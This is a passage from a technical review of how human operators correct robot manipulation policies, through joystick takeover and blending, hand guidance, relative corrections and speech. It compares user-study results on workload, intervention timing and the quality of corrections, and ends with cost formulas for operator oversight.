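| 5 left, 8.7 forward | 120° | 5 left, 8.7 forward | 2.5 right, 4.3 forward | 4.3 left, 8.2 forward |
| 10 left | 180° | 10 left | No movement | About 10 left |

With the fixed blend, the robot stops when the two commands are equal and opposite, so if the policy is already commanding top speed, an operator pushing the joystick fully against it can only hold the arm still. Agreement weighting solves this problem but nearly cancels moderate changes of course. An operator who steers 60 degrees away from the policy's path gets less than half a millimetre of forward movement. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that with either blend, the robot can also hit an obstacle if the policy is steering around one side of it and the operator pushes at an angle to that path. With agreement weighting, the operator can escape by pushing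 straight back against the policy.

The software makes this calculation jointly for movement in three directions and rotation about three axes. It handles the gripper separately, because half closing it is not a workable compromise between holding an object and letting go. After the operator opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the policy cannot reverse that for up to five seconds.

### Takeover and blending with a vision-language-action model

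In the user study by Zhou and colleagues, 14 people used a gamepad to help a vision-language-action model put cups on plates and objects in drawers in simulation. Thirteen of them also helped it stack cups and take a pen out of a cup with a real robot arm, which they watched through a webcam. In the teleoperation condition, participants used the gamepad without help from the model. Workload is the raw NASA-TLX score out of 100, and the other figures are percentages.

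| Measure | Policy alone | Teleoperation | Takeover | Fixed blend | Agreement-weighted blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3 | 44.0 | 65.5 | 44.0 | 75.0 |
| Success, real arm | 8.3 | 34.5 | 77.4 | 64.3 | 67.2 |
| Intervention share, simulation | 0 | 100 | 32.2 | 46.5 | 42.9 |
| Intervention share, real arm | 0 | 100 | 44.3 | 45.4 | 43.0 |
| Workload, simulation | None | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
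| Workload, real arm | None | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three ways of sharing control had roughly twice the success rate of teleoperation and lowered workload by 13 to 18 points. In simulation, takeover and agreement weighting lowered workload by similar amounts, but the fixed blend did not, even though participants using it gave input for less than half the time.

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that one task required a long movement against the policy's. This fits the bottom row of the table of movements, where the operator keeps pushing while the arm barely moves. The log records only that the operator is giving input, so a minute of productive steering looks the same in it as a minute of struggling against the policy. On the real arm, the same fixed blend reduced workload by 15 points. A fixed blend may therefore work well when the policy is heading roughly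 the right way but imprecisely, and badly when it is heading for the wrong place.

The participant with quadriplegia, whom Zhou and colleagues tested separately, also found the fixed blend the most demanding method. In simulation, he gave it a workload rating of 68.3, compared with 39.2 for teleoperation, 28.3 for agreement weighting and 25.0 for takeover. On the real arm, he rated all three shared methods as more work than teleoperation, which he rated 27.5. The fixed blend was again the highest, at 44.2.

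Neither takeover nor agreement weighting was clearly better. Agreement weighting succeeded more often in simulation, while takeover succeeded more often on the real arm. In simulation, seven participants ranked agreement weighting first and six ranked takeover first. On the real arm, takeover received six first-place votes, the fixed blend four, agreement weighting three and teleoperation none.

For skilled operators, shared control may mainly save time, whereas for the novices and casual users in the main study it often made the difference between success and failure. When an expert performed ten other simulated tasks, teleoperation succeeded 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the shared methods (92.6% to 97.4%). But successful runs took 46 seconds with teleoperation and only 11 to 13 seconds with shared control, with the expert giving input at most 30% of the time.

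### Blending while collecting training data

Blending also affects what the policy can learn, because the training data record the mixture of operator and policy input that the robot executed, rather than the operator's actions alone as in a full takeover. This mixture may be smoother than the operator's own movement, or it may contain some of the policy's mistake.

Smith and colleagues compared their blending method, BlenDAgger, with HG-DAgger, which uses takeover. BlenDAgger sets α from three quantities. S is the agreement between the two commands, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. C is the policy's confidence, from 0 to 1, which is higher when the current camera images and arm position resemble the training data. M is how far the operator pushes the controller, also from 0 to 1. The rule is

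α = f(S) · f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

If the operator's and policy's commands agree completely in a familiar situation and the operator pushes gently (M = 0.2), the policy keeps 91% of control. At half deflection it keeps 25%, and at full deflection almost none. Under the agreement rule that Zhou and colleagues used, pushing harder changes the size of the operator's command but not their share of control. BlenDAgger also calculates α separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so an operator can lift the can over the edge of the shelf while the policy still controls its rotation.

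#### How quickly the operator regains control

Smith and colleagues measured the time from the start of an intervention until the robot's movement came within 20% of the commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.15 seconds with takeover, 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger and 1.15 seconds with a fixed half-and-half blend. A correction that takes more than a second may be too late to stop a can from tipping over. The fixed blend's delay is consistent with the high workload that Zhou and colleagues found for their fixed blend, although Smith and colleagues did not measure workload in this test.

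The fixed blend still produced useful training data. On a simulated coffee-machine task, after three rounds of corrections and retraining, the policy succeeded in 15% of runs with the fixed blend, compared with 5% with takeover and 27% with BlenDAgger. A method can therefore help the policy learn while making the operator's job harder, so studies need to measure both.

#### Results with trained demonstrators and novices

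After five rounds, the trained demonstrators' BlenDAgger policy for scooping almonds succeeded in 50% of runs, compared with 15% for HG-DAgger. This lead was slightly larger than on the cupboard task. The advantage was smaller in simulation: 27% compared with 19% on the coffee task, and 12% compared with 5% on a microwave task. On a simpler pick-and-place task, both methods levelled off at about 90%, though BlenDAgger reached 85% with a third fewer episodes.

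The table compares BlenDAgger with HG-DAgger for the demonstrators and for the 14 novices, who corrected frozen policies. Bayes factors are in brackets; values above 3 favour a difference and values below 1/3 favour no difference.

| Measure | Trained demonstrators | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect data | 5.9% shorter (70.8) | Shorter (13.3) |
| Steps with operator input | Inconclusive (0.57) | Fewer (20.5) |
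| NASA-TLX workload | Not measured | Inconclusive (0.54) |
| Perceived smoothness | Not measured | Evidence against a difference (0.26) |
| Visits to very unfamiliar positions | Inconclusive (0.34) | Fewer (17.1) |
| Distance from training movements | Smaller (3.35) | Smaller (3.10) |

The Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the difference. For the demonstrators, the strongest evidence in the table is for a time saving of only 6%. The novices' times cover only successful episodes. Novices made fewer inputs with BlenDAgger, but the study doesn't show whether the work felt any easier.

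Novices also did not notice a smoother robot, although the jumps in the robot's commands when control changed were 57% smaller with BlenDAgger. Perhaps the jumps were already too small to bother anyone, since both methods smoothed the start of each intervention. The reduction may matter more for the policy, which learns from the recorded commands, than for the operator.

The novices' corrections improved the policies less than those of the demonstrators, who used a different controller. Even so, BlenDAgger raised performance with the novices' corrections in all four combinations of task and starting policy, and it beat HG-DAgger in three of them. On the almond task, training on the novices' takeovers reduced full success to zero for both starting policies. Blending may therefore protect a policy from some poor corrections.

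### Pushing the arm

With a joystick, the operator has to translate an intended movement into movements of a small stick, often while watching the arm from another angle. In kinesthetic guidance, the operator holds the arm and pushes it where it should go. This requires a robot that yields to pressure and an operator within reach.

How much an operator has to push a robot depends on how it responds to each push. In a user study from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), participants pushed a robot arm away from an unwanted path during 15-second movements. In one condition, the arm yielded to the push but kept its original plan, so it returned to its old path when the person let go. In the other, it treated each push as evidence of what the person wanted and changed its plan. Participants used significantly less force and spent significantly less time pushing when the robot learned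 from them. The robot planned its path from a set of adjustable preferences, such as how to carry a cup, rather than using a policy that works from camera images.

More recent comparisons with teleoperation mostly concern full demonstrations. In *DexDirect* (2026), participants showed a robot arm a task either by guiding it by hand or by using one of two teleoperation systems. The mean raw NASA-TLX score was 2.01 for hand guidance, compared with 3.08 and 3.81 for the teleoperation systems, on a short scale where lower is better. The largest differences were in mental demand. Physical demand was higher with hand guidance, at 3.23 compared with 2.72 and 2.62. Hand guidance also took less practice than teleoperation in *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025). Policies trained on hand-guided demonstrations were the best at opening a drawer and flipping a glass but did worse at pressing down a sanitizer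 pump, which takes strong contact force.

These advantages may not carry over to corrections. A person giving a demonstration is already standing at the robot and guides it from start to finish, while a person supervising from a desk may have to walk over to give a three-second push. The robot is also moving under its own policy when the person takes hold of it to correct it.

*PAKT* (2026) uses hand guidance for interventions, but only one trained operator, who knew which method was which, compared it with teleoperation. According to the paper, establishing a general advantage would require a study with several users and a balanced order of methods. It also cites a 20-person study by Dall'Alba and Boriero in which programming the robot by gamepad teleoperation took longer but produced shorter movements and lower contact forces. Hand guidance can also interfere with sensing, because the operator's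 hands can block an external camera and a robot that estimates force from its joints can't distinguish a person's push from contact with a table.

### Adjusting the robot's path

An operator can also correct a robot by adding a small change to its planned movement, such as "two centimetres further left" or "press harder". This is called a relative correction. The equation is

x = x_planned + δ

where δ is the operator's adjustment. Unlike in blending, the operator's input does not reduce the robot's share of the command. If the robot is moving 10 mm to the right and the operator adds 3 mm forward, it moves 10 mm right and 3 mm forward. The operator has to judge only the error in the path, but also has to know what the robot is about to do, because the same adjustment has a different result if the plan changes.

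Hagenow, Senft and colleagues (2021), in *Corrective Shared Autonomy for Addressing Task Variability*, tested this on three tasks from aircraft manufacturing. Six people did each task by hand, by remote control and by correcting a programmed path. Under remote control, the participant steered the tool's position while the robot kept it at the right angle to the surface. The programmed paths contained deliberate errors, such as two rivets 3 mm out of line and a roller pass that left a crease in a sheet of vinyl. The table shows the mean time spent giving input and the total time, in seconds.

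| Task | By hand | Remote control | Relative corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting rivets | 7.9 of 8.5 | 34.9 of 64.0 | 9.8 of 44.3 |
| Polishing | 7.7 of 7.7 | 21.5 of 24.1 | 6.3 of 12.3 |
| Applying vinyl | 45.9 of 47.2 | 46.5 of 82.7 | 14.7 of 118.6 |

Relative corrections needed the least input in the vinyl task but took the longest overall. Participants were active for 12% of the time and had to watch for the remaining 104 seconds, partly because the researchers had slowed the robot to give them time to spot errors. Participants tended to rate relative corrections as less physically demanding and less effortful than the alternatives. With only six participants, however, the researchers reported averages and ran no significance tests. The errors were also in the same places every time, and participants had a practice trial, so they may have known when to expect errors.

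#### Corrections that fade

A relative correction can stay in effect after the operator lets go. Pan, Cheng and Hughes (2025), in *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation*, added the operator's last adjustment v to the policy's movements and let it fade:

correction after n steps = v · (1 − r)^n

where r is the rate of decay. If the operator shifts the gripper by 10 mm and r is 0.1, the shift is still 5.9 mm after five steps and 3.5 mm after ten. This suits a policy that keeps making the same error for a few seconds, such as reaching slightly to one side of a raspberry. If the error ends suddenly, the remaining adjustment becomes a new one.

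Pan and colleagues' robot used a learned policy with camera images to pick artificial raspberries and wipe stains from a whiteboard. Fading corrections required operator input on about 30% fewer steps than takeover. This measure favours fading corrections, because the adjustment continues on steps that don't count as operator input. The experiment did not compare several users or measure workload, so it doesn't show whether operators found it easier to predict and manage a fading adjustment than to steer the robot themselves.

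#### Asking for the smallest useful correction

In *REALM*, Hagenow and Shah (2025) had the robot choose what kind of help to request. At each decision, its policy generated 50 ways to continue. If these formed two distinct groups, such as paths to a red bin and a blue bin, the operator chose one by pressing a button. If they differed mainly along one dimension, such as the rotation of a workpiece, the operator adjusted only that dimension. If they spread out in many directions, the operator took over completely. To choose, the software estimated how much uncertainty each kind of help would leave and penalized kinds that required more input.

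Ten people compared this system with one that requested a full takeover whenever the policy was uncertain. Everyone completed the task with both systems, but the mixed system took significantly less time and input. The difference in input depends partly on how the researchers scored it. They counted 12 time steps of takeover as 60, 12 steps of adjusting one dimension as 12, and a choice between two paths as 1. The time saving is stronger evidence because it does not depend on this scoring.

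The NASA-TLX ratings did not differ significantly, but with only ten participants this is weak evidence that the workload was the same. Seven participants preferred the mixed system, while the other three liked having a single mode and more control. The policy had no camera images, so it needed help at the same three points in every run. It would be harder to learn when to expect each kind of request from a robot that fails less predictably.

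### Speech combined with a joystick

Speech leaves the hands free and can express a goal that would take many joystick movements to convey, but it is less suited to last-moment corrections. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people told an assistive robot to scratch in a different place or feed them faster, and the robot changed its movement an average of 1.7 seconds after they finished speaking. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel 17 centimetres in that time, plus the distance it covered while the person was speaking.

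Speech can instead change which movements the joystick controls. In the system from *No, to the Right* (2023), the user did this with a phrase such as "tilt down a little bit" and then made the correction by hand. The user needed to say only roughly what was wrong.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combined speech and a joystick with a vision-language-action model, without retraining it. The user told the robot what to do, for example "put the grape in the drawer", and the model carried out the large movements. When a wrist camera showed that the gripper was close to an object, and the model was about to open or close the gripper, the robot handed control of the grasp or release to the user. The user could also intervene at any other time.

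During an intervention, the software used the joystick command to guide the model as it generated the next movement, instead of averaging that command with the model's finished one. Suppose the model rates passing 5 centimetres to the left or right of a cup as equally good, and the operator's command points 3 centimetres to the right. If the model generates the left-hand path, a half-and-half average goes 1 centimetre to the left and hits the cup. The software can instead treat the joystick command as an imprecise measurement of what the operator wants. If its typical error is 4 centimetres, the right-hand path becomes about 87% likely and the left-hand path 13%, and the robot follows one of them. Song and colleagues used a faster approximation of this calculation. In a separate test on the drawer task, it produced significantly shorter movements than averaging did.

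#### What the user study found

Seventeen novices had seven minutes to rearrange a table to match a photograph. They had to open a drawer, put away two items of food, and place a pen and a tube of toothpaste in cups. They did this with a joystick alone, with speech alone and with the combined system.

| Measure | Joystick alone | Speech alone | Speech and joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the task completed | 96.3% | 13.7% | 91.3% |
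| Mean time (seconds) | 305.9 | Always ran out of time | 324.5 |
| Time using the joystick | 100% | 0% | 41.7% |
| Time speaking | 0% | Not reported | 14.8% |

The combined system was slightly slower than the joystick alone, and participants completed slightly less of the task with it, but they used the joystick for only about 135 seconds instead of 306. Including speech, they were active for about 183 seconds, 40% less than with the joystick alone. They rated the combined system as significantly less demanding, both mentally and physically. They also rated it as quicker, although it was slower, perhaps because time seems to pass faster when someone is not steering. But they trusted it less. Speech alone took the least physical effort and caused the most frustration, because the model often interpreted the instruction correctly but failed to grasp the object.

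Song and colleagues report that the slower people were with the joystick, the more time they tended to save with the combined system (a correlation of 0.76). Much of this could be a statistical artefact, because time saved is calculated from joystick time. If times with the two systems were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would still be about 0.71. A more convincing result is that people who were slower with the joystick also had a larger drop in frustration when they used the combined system.

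The study does not show how much of the reduction in workload came from speech. Participants mostly used speech to give the robot its next task, and they corrected its movements with the joystick. Workload might have fallen just as much if the robot had received the same instructions in advance and participants had made corrections only with the joystick.

### Comparisons that are missing

Operators gave input for about 44% of the time with takeover in the real-arm study by Zhou and colleagues, 57% with speech and a joystick in the study by Song and colleagues, and 12% with relative corrections when applying vinyl. These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the robots needed different amounts of help. The policy in the study by Zhou and colleagues failed in more than nine out of ten runs without help, whereas the vinyl robot followed a path that was wrong in one known place.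 The researchers also counted input differently, and only Song and colleagues included speech.

The baseline is another problem, because Song and colleagues compared their system with a joystick that had no help from the policy. An operator who already has a policy would more likely let it run and take over when it fails, and that might have saved much of the same effort. Zhou and colleagues, Smith and colleagues, and Hagenow and Shah included takeover in their comparisons, but only Smith and colleagues both measured workload and retrained a policy on the participants' corrections.

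None of these studies had the same people correct the same learned policy by pushing the arm, by joystick and by speech. Such a study would need to measure the time it takes to reach the robot or finish a sentence, since a correction that is easy to give may still come too late. It would also need to test both small position errors and mistakes about the goal, because a push is a natural way to move a gripper one centimetre, while a robot that has picked up the wrong object may need only a few words.

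## When people correct a robot, and how good their corrections are

A log records when an operator took over and what they did, but not why. Methods that learn from interventions therefore rely on assumptions, usually some version of these three: people intervene only when the robot is about to fail; they judge this accurately, so the robot was doing well whenever they left it alone; and their actions are better than what the robot would have done. HG-DAgger depends on the third assumption because it trains the policy to copy every correction. Liu and colleagues depend on the first when they give no weight to the robot's last 15 actions before a takeover.

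Studies have found that people sometimes miss a robot's failures, intervene when they don't need to, or make poor corrections. These errors add to the burden of oversight because they take time to repair and can mislead the policy.

### Learning from the absence of intervention

Spencer and colleagues' method learns from the times when the expert does not intervene as well as from the corrections. It treats the robot's movements as good enough while the expert leaves it alone, and as bad just before a takeover. It treats the expert's own movements as good and scores them above any other movement in the same situation. On a real car driving indoors, the method learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of expert control, although the expert also had to watch the rest of the driving.

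The paper's reviewers pointed out several weaknesses. Nobody can pay attention all the time, so an expert who doesn't take over may have looked away. The developers choose how many movements before a takeover count as bad, and a poor choice mislabels some movements. An expert who passes an obstacle on the left one day and on the right the next gives the method contradictory scores.

The more often a robot fails, the less reliably the absence of a correction indicates success. Suppose an operator overlooks 5% of failures and never intervenes needlessly. If the robot fails in 25 of 100 runs, about one of the 76 uncorrected runs is a failure, or 1.6%. If it fails in 75, almost four of the 29 uncorrected runs are failures, or 13%. Uncorrected runs are therefore much less reliable as examples of success at the start of training, when the policy is poor, even if the operator is equally attentive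 throughout.

### Good robots and poor robots

Wang and colleagues used their scripted shape-sorting arm to test how a robot's reliability affects the people correcting it. The 60 participants each supervised 64 trials and corrected the arm by pushing it. A "good" robot would succeed unaided in 75% of trials and a "poor" one in 25%.

They also varied how easily participants could tell where the arm was going. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the direction of the target so that an observer could identify the target early. Illegible motion first headed toward holes other than the target.

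The researchers expected people to trust the good robot more, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They also expected distrust of the poor robot to cause needless corrections. They reported the opposite of all three predictions.

| Measure (mean, as reported) | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time before correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Time before correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
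| Path remaining at correction, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Path remaining at correction, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Uncorrected trials that were failures | 4.1% | 7.1% |

With predictable or legible motion, people let the poor robot cover about 95% of its path before correcting it, and the good robot about 85%. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot of a good robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly failing. Alternatively, people with the poor robot, who had 48 failures to correct instead of 16, may have waited until they were sure another push was necessary. A larger share of the good robot's corrections were also needless, and if these tended to come early,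 they would have lowered its average time of correction.

Legible motion did not make people's corrections significantly earlier or their judgments more accurate, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

#### The error rates do not add up

The paper's reported error rates don't match its correction counts. The poor robot was scripted to fail in 1,440 of 1,920 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they corrected about 1,278. Needless corrections in 2% of the 480 successes would add about 10, for a total of 1,288, but the paper reports 1,411. For the good robot, the rates imply 608 corrections, but the paper reports 539.

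Either of two simple mistakes would make the figures fit much better. The researchers may have divided by the wrong totals, so that the last row of the table actually shows the rates of missed failures. In that case, people missed 4% of the poor robot's failures and 7% of the good robot's, and needlessly corrected about 6% of each robot's successes. Alternatively, the labels "poor" and "good" may be swapped for missed failures and for uncorrected trials. People would then have missed 3% of the poor robot's failures and 11% of the good robot's, and the rates of needless correction would stay as reported.

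In both cases, people missed more of the good robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted. The reported reversal is therefore unreliable unless the raw data support it. The timing results do not depend on these rates.

The paper also advises developers to be more cautious about treating non-intervention as approval when the robot is good. Either mix-up would reverse that advice, because failures would make up 11% or 7% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials, compared with 3% or 4% of the good robot's.

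### Predicting when a person will intervene

Instead of assuming that people always notice failures, a learning method can estimate how likely they are to intervene. Korkmaz and Bıyık do this in MILE by comparing the movement the person would make with the one they expect from the robot. In simplified form,

probability of intervening = Φ(Q_human − Q_robot − c)

Q_human is how well the task would go after the person's own movement, and Q_robot is how well it would go after the movement they expect from the robot. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ converts the result to a probability, giving 50% for 0, 84% for 1 and 16% for −1.

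Suppose c is 1 and a robot is reaching quickly past a jar at the edge of a worktop. If the jar is glass, the person's own movement might be better by 2 points, and the probability that they intervene is 84%. If it is plastic, less is at stake and the difference might be 0.5, which lowers the probability to 31%. An awkward controller would raise c and make interventions rarer in both cases.

MILE trains two networks together on the log. One is the policy, and the other predicts what the person expects the robot to do. If the person does not intervene, MILE infers that the movement they expected was probably not much worse than the one they would have made. The policy can therefore learn from periods without corrections, but MILE does not treat every robot movement in them as correct. When one person supervised a real arm inserting a block, the policy reached 80% success after four rounds of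 three runs each, while methods that copied the recorded movements improved little.

In the study with ten people, MILE predicted interventions better than both a plain network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicted "no intervention". People intervened in 30% to 40% of the steps, so that rule would have been right 60% to 70% of the time. The paper shows MILE's accuracy only in a graph, so we can't tell exactly how much better it was.

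Wang and colleagues' participants corrected the good robot earlier, which conflicts with MILE's model, in which people are less likely to intervene when they expect the robot to do well. A model could allow for this by letting people's standards rise with the robot's record, but MILE's c is fixed for each task. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that their model uses only the current situation and assumes that people accurately understand what the robot will do. A real operator may watch for a while to see whether the robot recovers.

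#### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that people consider the recent past when they correct a robot. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). The researchers recorded about 2,000 attempts. They also trained a separate network to estimate the value of each situation, which is higher when the robot is closer to success.

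People tended to intervene after the value, a measure of the robot's progress, had levelled off or fallen. The robot's next movement at those times was about as good, relative to the best available one, as when people did not intervene. Participants were told to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect their instructions.

The researchers built this into a model in which intervention becomes more likely when the change in value over the last few steps is below a threshold. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, intervention becomes more likely after a setback, when value has fallen, rather than after a pause.

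| Prediction method | Interventions it predicted | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the robot's next movement | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Recent progress | 60.6% | 17.5% |

The progress model predicted most interventions in data it had not seen, but more than four in five of its predictions were false alarms. The model is more useful for simulating operators. When four people each supervised six learning methods on two tasks, the methods' final success rates ranked in the same order as with simulated operators.

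### Novices and experts

The timing of interventions also depends on experience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics, and five experts. Participants supervised a simulated tracked robot that used conventional navigation software to explore four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

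Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so differences in timing could not come from the robot. Each recording included a point where the robot got stuck or chose a poor route. After the session, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot would cover.

Novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediates and experts, usually at a visible sign of trouble such as the robot stopping near a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover and intervened closer to the planned failure. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered in that time.

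All groups usually placed the waypoint near the robot, but a waypoint also sets the direction the robot should face. Experts turned the robot away from the obstacle. Novices and intermediates often set a poor direction, which caused detours. In one tunnel, they sent the robot into the narrow passage where it would get stuck.

The robot explored significantly more after help from experts or intermediates than it did alone, but not after help from novices (p = 0.13). Some of the novices' interventions made the result worse. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with help from any group, because its only serious mistake came near the end and few participants noticed it.

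Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their skill. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 and experts at 6.8, while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2 despite doing better than novices. Eight people did not answer this question. The main analysis treated the 108 interventions as independent, although each person supplied four, and only five participants were experts. The differences between groups are therefore less certain than the p-values indicate.

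These results concern rescues, and they don't show that operators should also wait when the aim is to collect training data.

### Whether the correction is better than the robot's movement

#### Comparing the two movements

It is hard to say whether a correction was better than what the robot would have done, because only one of them happened. Teegavarapu and colleagues used their value network to estimate the answer. The robot received a reward only for finishing, and each step of delay reduced the value by a fixed percentage. With a reduction of 1% per step, as in the study's simulated training, the value of a movement is approximately

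Q = 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of steps still needed if the robot acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose the arm would need 50 more steps after the operator's movement and 60 after the robot's. Their values are 0.61 and 0.55, so the operator's movement counts as better.

By this measure, the human movement was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. An intervention can succeed overall even if a single movement in it scores worse, so the 51.8% figure does not mean that nearly half of the corrections failed. The measure also counts a small advantage as much as a large one.

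During an intervention, a human movement multiplied the number of steps needed to finish by 3.16 on average, compared with the best available movement. In full demonstrations, the figure was 1.91. Taking over in the middle of a task therefore seems harder than doing it from the start, perhaps because the operator has to begin from an awkward position the robot created.

The second score covers the whole intervention and equals the reduction in the number of steps needed to finish, divided by the intervention's length in steps. If an operator takes over for 20 steps and reduces the distance to the goal from 60 steps to 50, the score is 10 / 20, or 0.5. If the arm instead ends up 65 steps away, the score is −0.25. In 83.0% of interventions, the score was below 1, the level of near-expert progress, and in 30.1% the robot ended up further from the goal than it started. We don't know how often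 the robot would have moved further from the goal if it had continued alone, so we can't tell from this figure how many interventions were harmful.

All three scores depend on the value network, whose estimates may be poor in situations that were rare in its training data. The scores may also penalize people for solving the task differently. If the network has learned to favor grasping an object from the left, a good grasp from the right may look like a detour. Teegavarapu and colleagues think such differences explain much of the gap between human movements and those of the final policies. Participants controlled the arm with a 3D mouse, so the device may have caused some of the poor corrections.

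#### Effort and precision

Many methods that learn from pushes on the arm assume a trade-off between precision and effort. A person who wants to save effort may stop when the arm is roughly in the right place, so the robot should not treat the arm's final position as exactly what they wanted. Wang and colleagues measured precision by how close the gripper was to its correct position and angle at the end of a correction, and effort by the force on the joints over time.

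They report that greater effort went with greater precision, but only weakly. For the poor robot, the correlation was 0.18 with predictable motion, 0.17 with illegible motion and 0.01 with legible motion. For the good robot, it was between 0.02 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.18 means effort accounts for only about 3% of the variation in precision when both are measured as ranks (0.18² ≈ 0.03).

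The difference between predictable and legible motion for the poor robot was significant (p = 0.0075), but it would not have been if the researchers had corrected for all 11 comparisons in their table. The results give little reason to think that a hard push is a precise one. They also don't show whether people deliberately accept a rough correction to save effort, since a hard push may mean that the arm had further to go.

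### Learning from imperfect corrections

Developers can make training less dependent on good corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the value of movements made during an intervention. This encourages the policy to explore what the operator did, but which movements it keeps still depends on the reward for finishing the task. The bonus has less effect as interventions become rarer.

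If the method also passed the bonus back to earlier steps, it would reward the mistakes that made the operator intervene. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two value estimates, one with the bonus and one without, and using the one without the bonus to evaluate what comes next.

The researchers compared Q-OIL with the same training without the bonus. Both versions added small adjustments to a vision-language-action model's movements. With Q-OIL, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 test runs, compared with none without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten runs, compared with three. These tests were small. In simulation, methods that copied the operators' corrections did about as well as Q-OIL when the simulated operators were perfect, but fell behind as the operators got worse. This suggests that Q-OIL is useful mainly when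 corrections are poor.

#### Adjusting for personal habits

Another approach is to repair the corrections themselves. In *MIND MELD*, an older driving-simulator study, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues assumed that each person makes consistent mistakes, such as turning the wheel too far or too late. If a person's habits are known, software can estimate what they should have done.

A first group of 76 people watched recorded drives and turned a steering wheel to show how they would correct the car. The researchers calculated the ideal steering for each moment and trained a network to predict how far each person's steering was from it. The network used the person's steering just before and after each moment, along with a few numbers describing their style.

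The software learned only those style numbers for each of 42 new people, using the same recorded drives. The participants then taught a car to reach a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. If someone turned the wheel to 30 degrees and the network estimated that this was 10 degrees too far, the car learned from 20 degrees instead.

On the recorded drives, these adjustments improved the new participants' steering labels by 37.6%. The style numbers correlated with how much people over- or under-steered (−0.47) and how early or late they steered (0.49). With the adjusted labels, the car reached the ball 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, which used the unadjusted labels. The advantage was larger for people who tended to steer late.

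Participants also rated MIND MELD 8.1 points lower than DAgger on NASA-TLX workload. They did the same job with both methods, so the difference probably came from seeing the car learn faster. This result supports the concern that workload ratings partly reflect the robot's success.

The car did not respond to the wheel while participants were correcting it, so some of their errors may have come from steering without feedback and would be smaller in a takeover. Schrum and colleagues also had to calculate ideal answers for the recorded drives, and they adjusted only the wheel angle, whereas a robot arm moves in more directions. A person's habits may also change with practice.

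### What these errors add to the cost of oversight

The formula for operator burden, C(L + I), gives the same cost to a needless intervention as to a necessary one and no cost to a failure that the operator misses. Adding both errors gives the expected cost per run:

cost = [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)u] × t + p × m × F

Here p is the robot's failure rate without help, m is the share of failures the operator misses, and u is the share of successful runs in which the operator intervenes needlessly. An intervention takes time t, including the switch, and repairing a missed failure takes time F. The formula assumes that every intervention works and, like the original, leaves out monitoring.

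Suppose the operator misses 7% of failures and intervenes needlessly in 6% of successful runs, one possible reading of the good-robot results from Wang and colleagues. Suppose also that each intervention takes 20 seconds and clearing up after a missed failure takes two minutes. The table shows the operator's time over 100 runs.

| Cost in seconds | Robot fails in 25% of runs | Robot fails in 5% of runs |
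|---|---|---|
| Necessary interventions | 465 | 93 |
| Needless interventions | 90 | 114 |
| Missed failures | 210 | 42 |
| Total | 765 | 249 |

The robot on the right fails a fifth as often, but the total time lost falls only to about a third, because the operator has more successful runs to interrupt by mistake. The operator's errors account for more than half of the remaining time. If people also become stricter as a robot improves, they will intervene needlessly even more often. A single missed failure can still matter more than all the lost time if it breaks something expensive.

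Poor corrections make each rescue take longer. If 30% of interventions fail and the operator tries again with the same chance of success, each rescue takes an average of 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, interventions. Necessary interventions with the robot on the left would then take 664 seconds instead of 465. The 30% is only an illustration, since an intervention that sets the robot back may still leave it in a position to finish.

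The effect on training can matter more than the lost time. A needless correction may still show the policy a valid way to do the task, so it mainly wastes effort. A missed failure is worse if the method treats non-intervention as approval, because the policy then learns to repeat the mistake. Poor corrections can also make the policy worse, as when novices' takeovers reduced the almond-scooping policy's full success rate to zero. Developers then have to filter the data or collect more, and someone has to supervise the robot again in the meantime.

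## Whether corrections reduce the operator's later work

Developers accept the effort of correcting a robot partly because they expect the retrained policy to fail less often and leave the operator less to do. Whether the work saved later exceeds that effort depends on how much the policy improves, how many more times the robot will do the task, and whether someone still has to watch it.

### The break-even calculation

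The number of later episodes needed to recover the operator's effort is

N = E / S

where E is the operator time spent while collecting corrections and S is the operator time saved in each episode after retraining.

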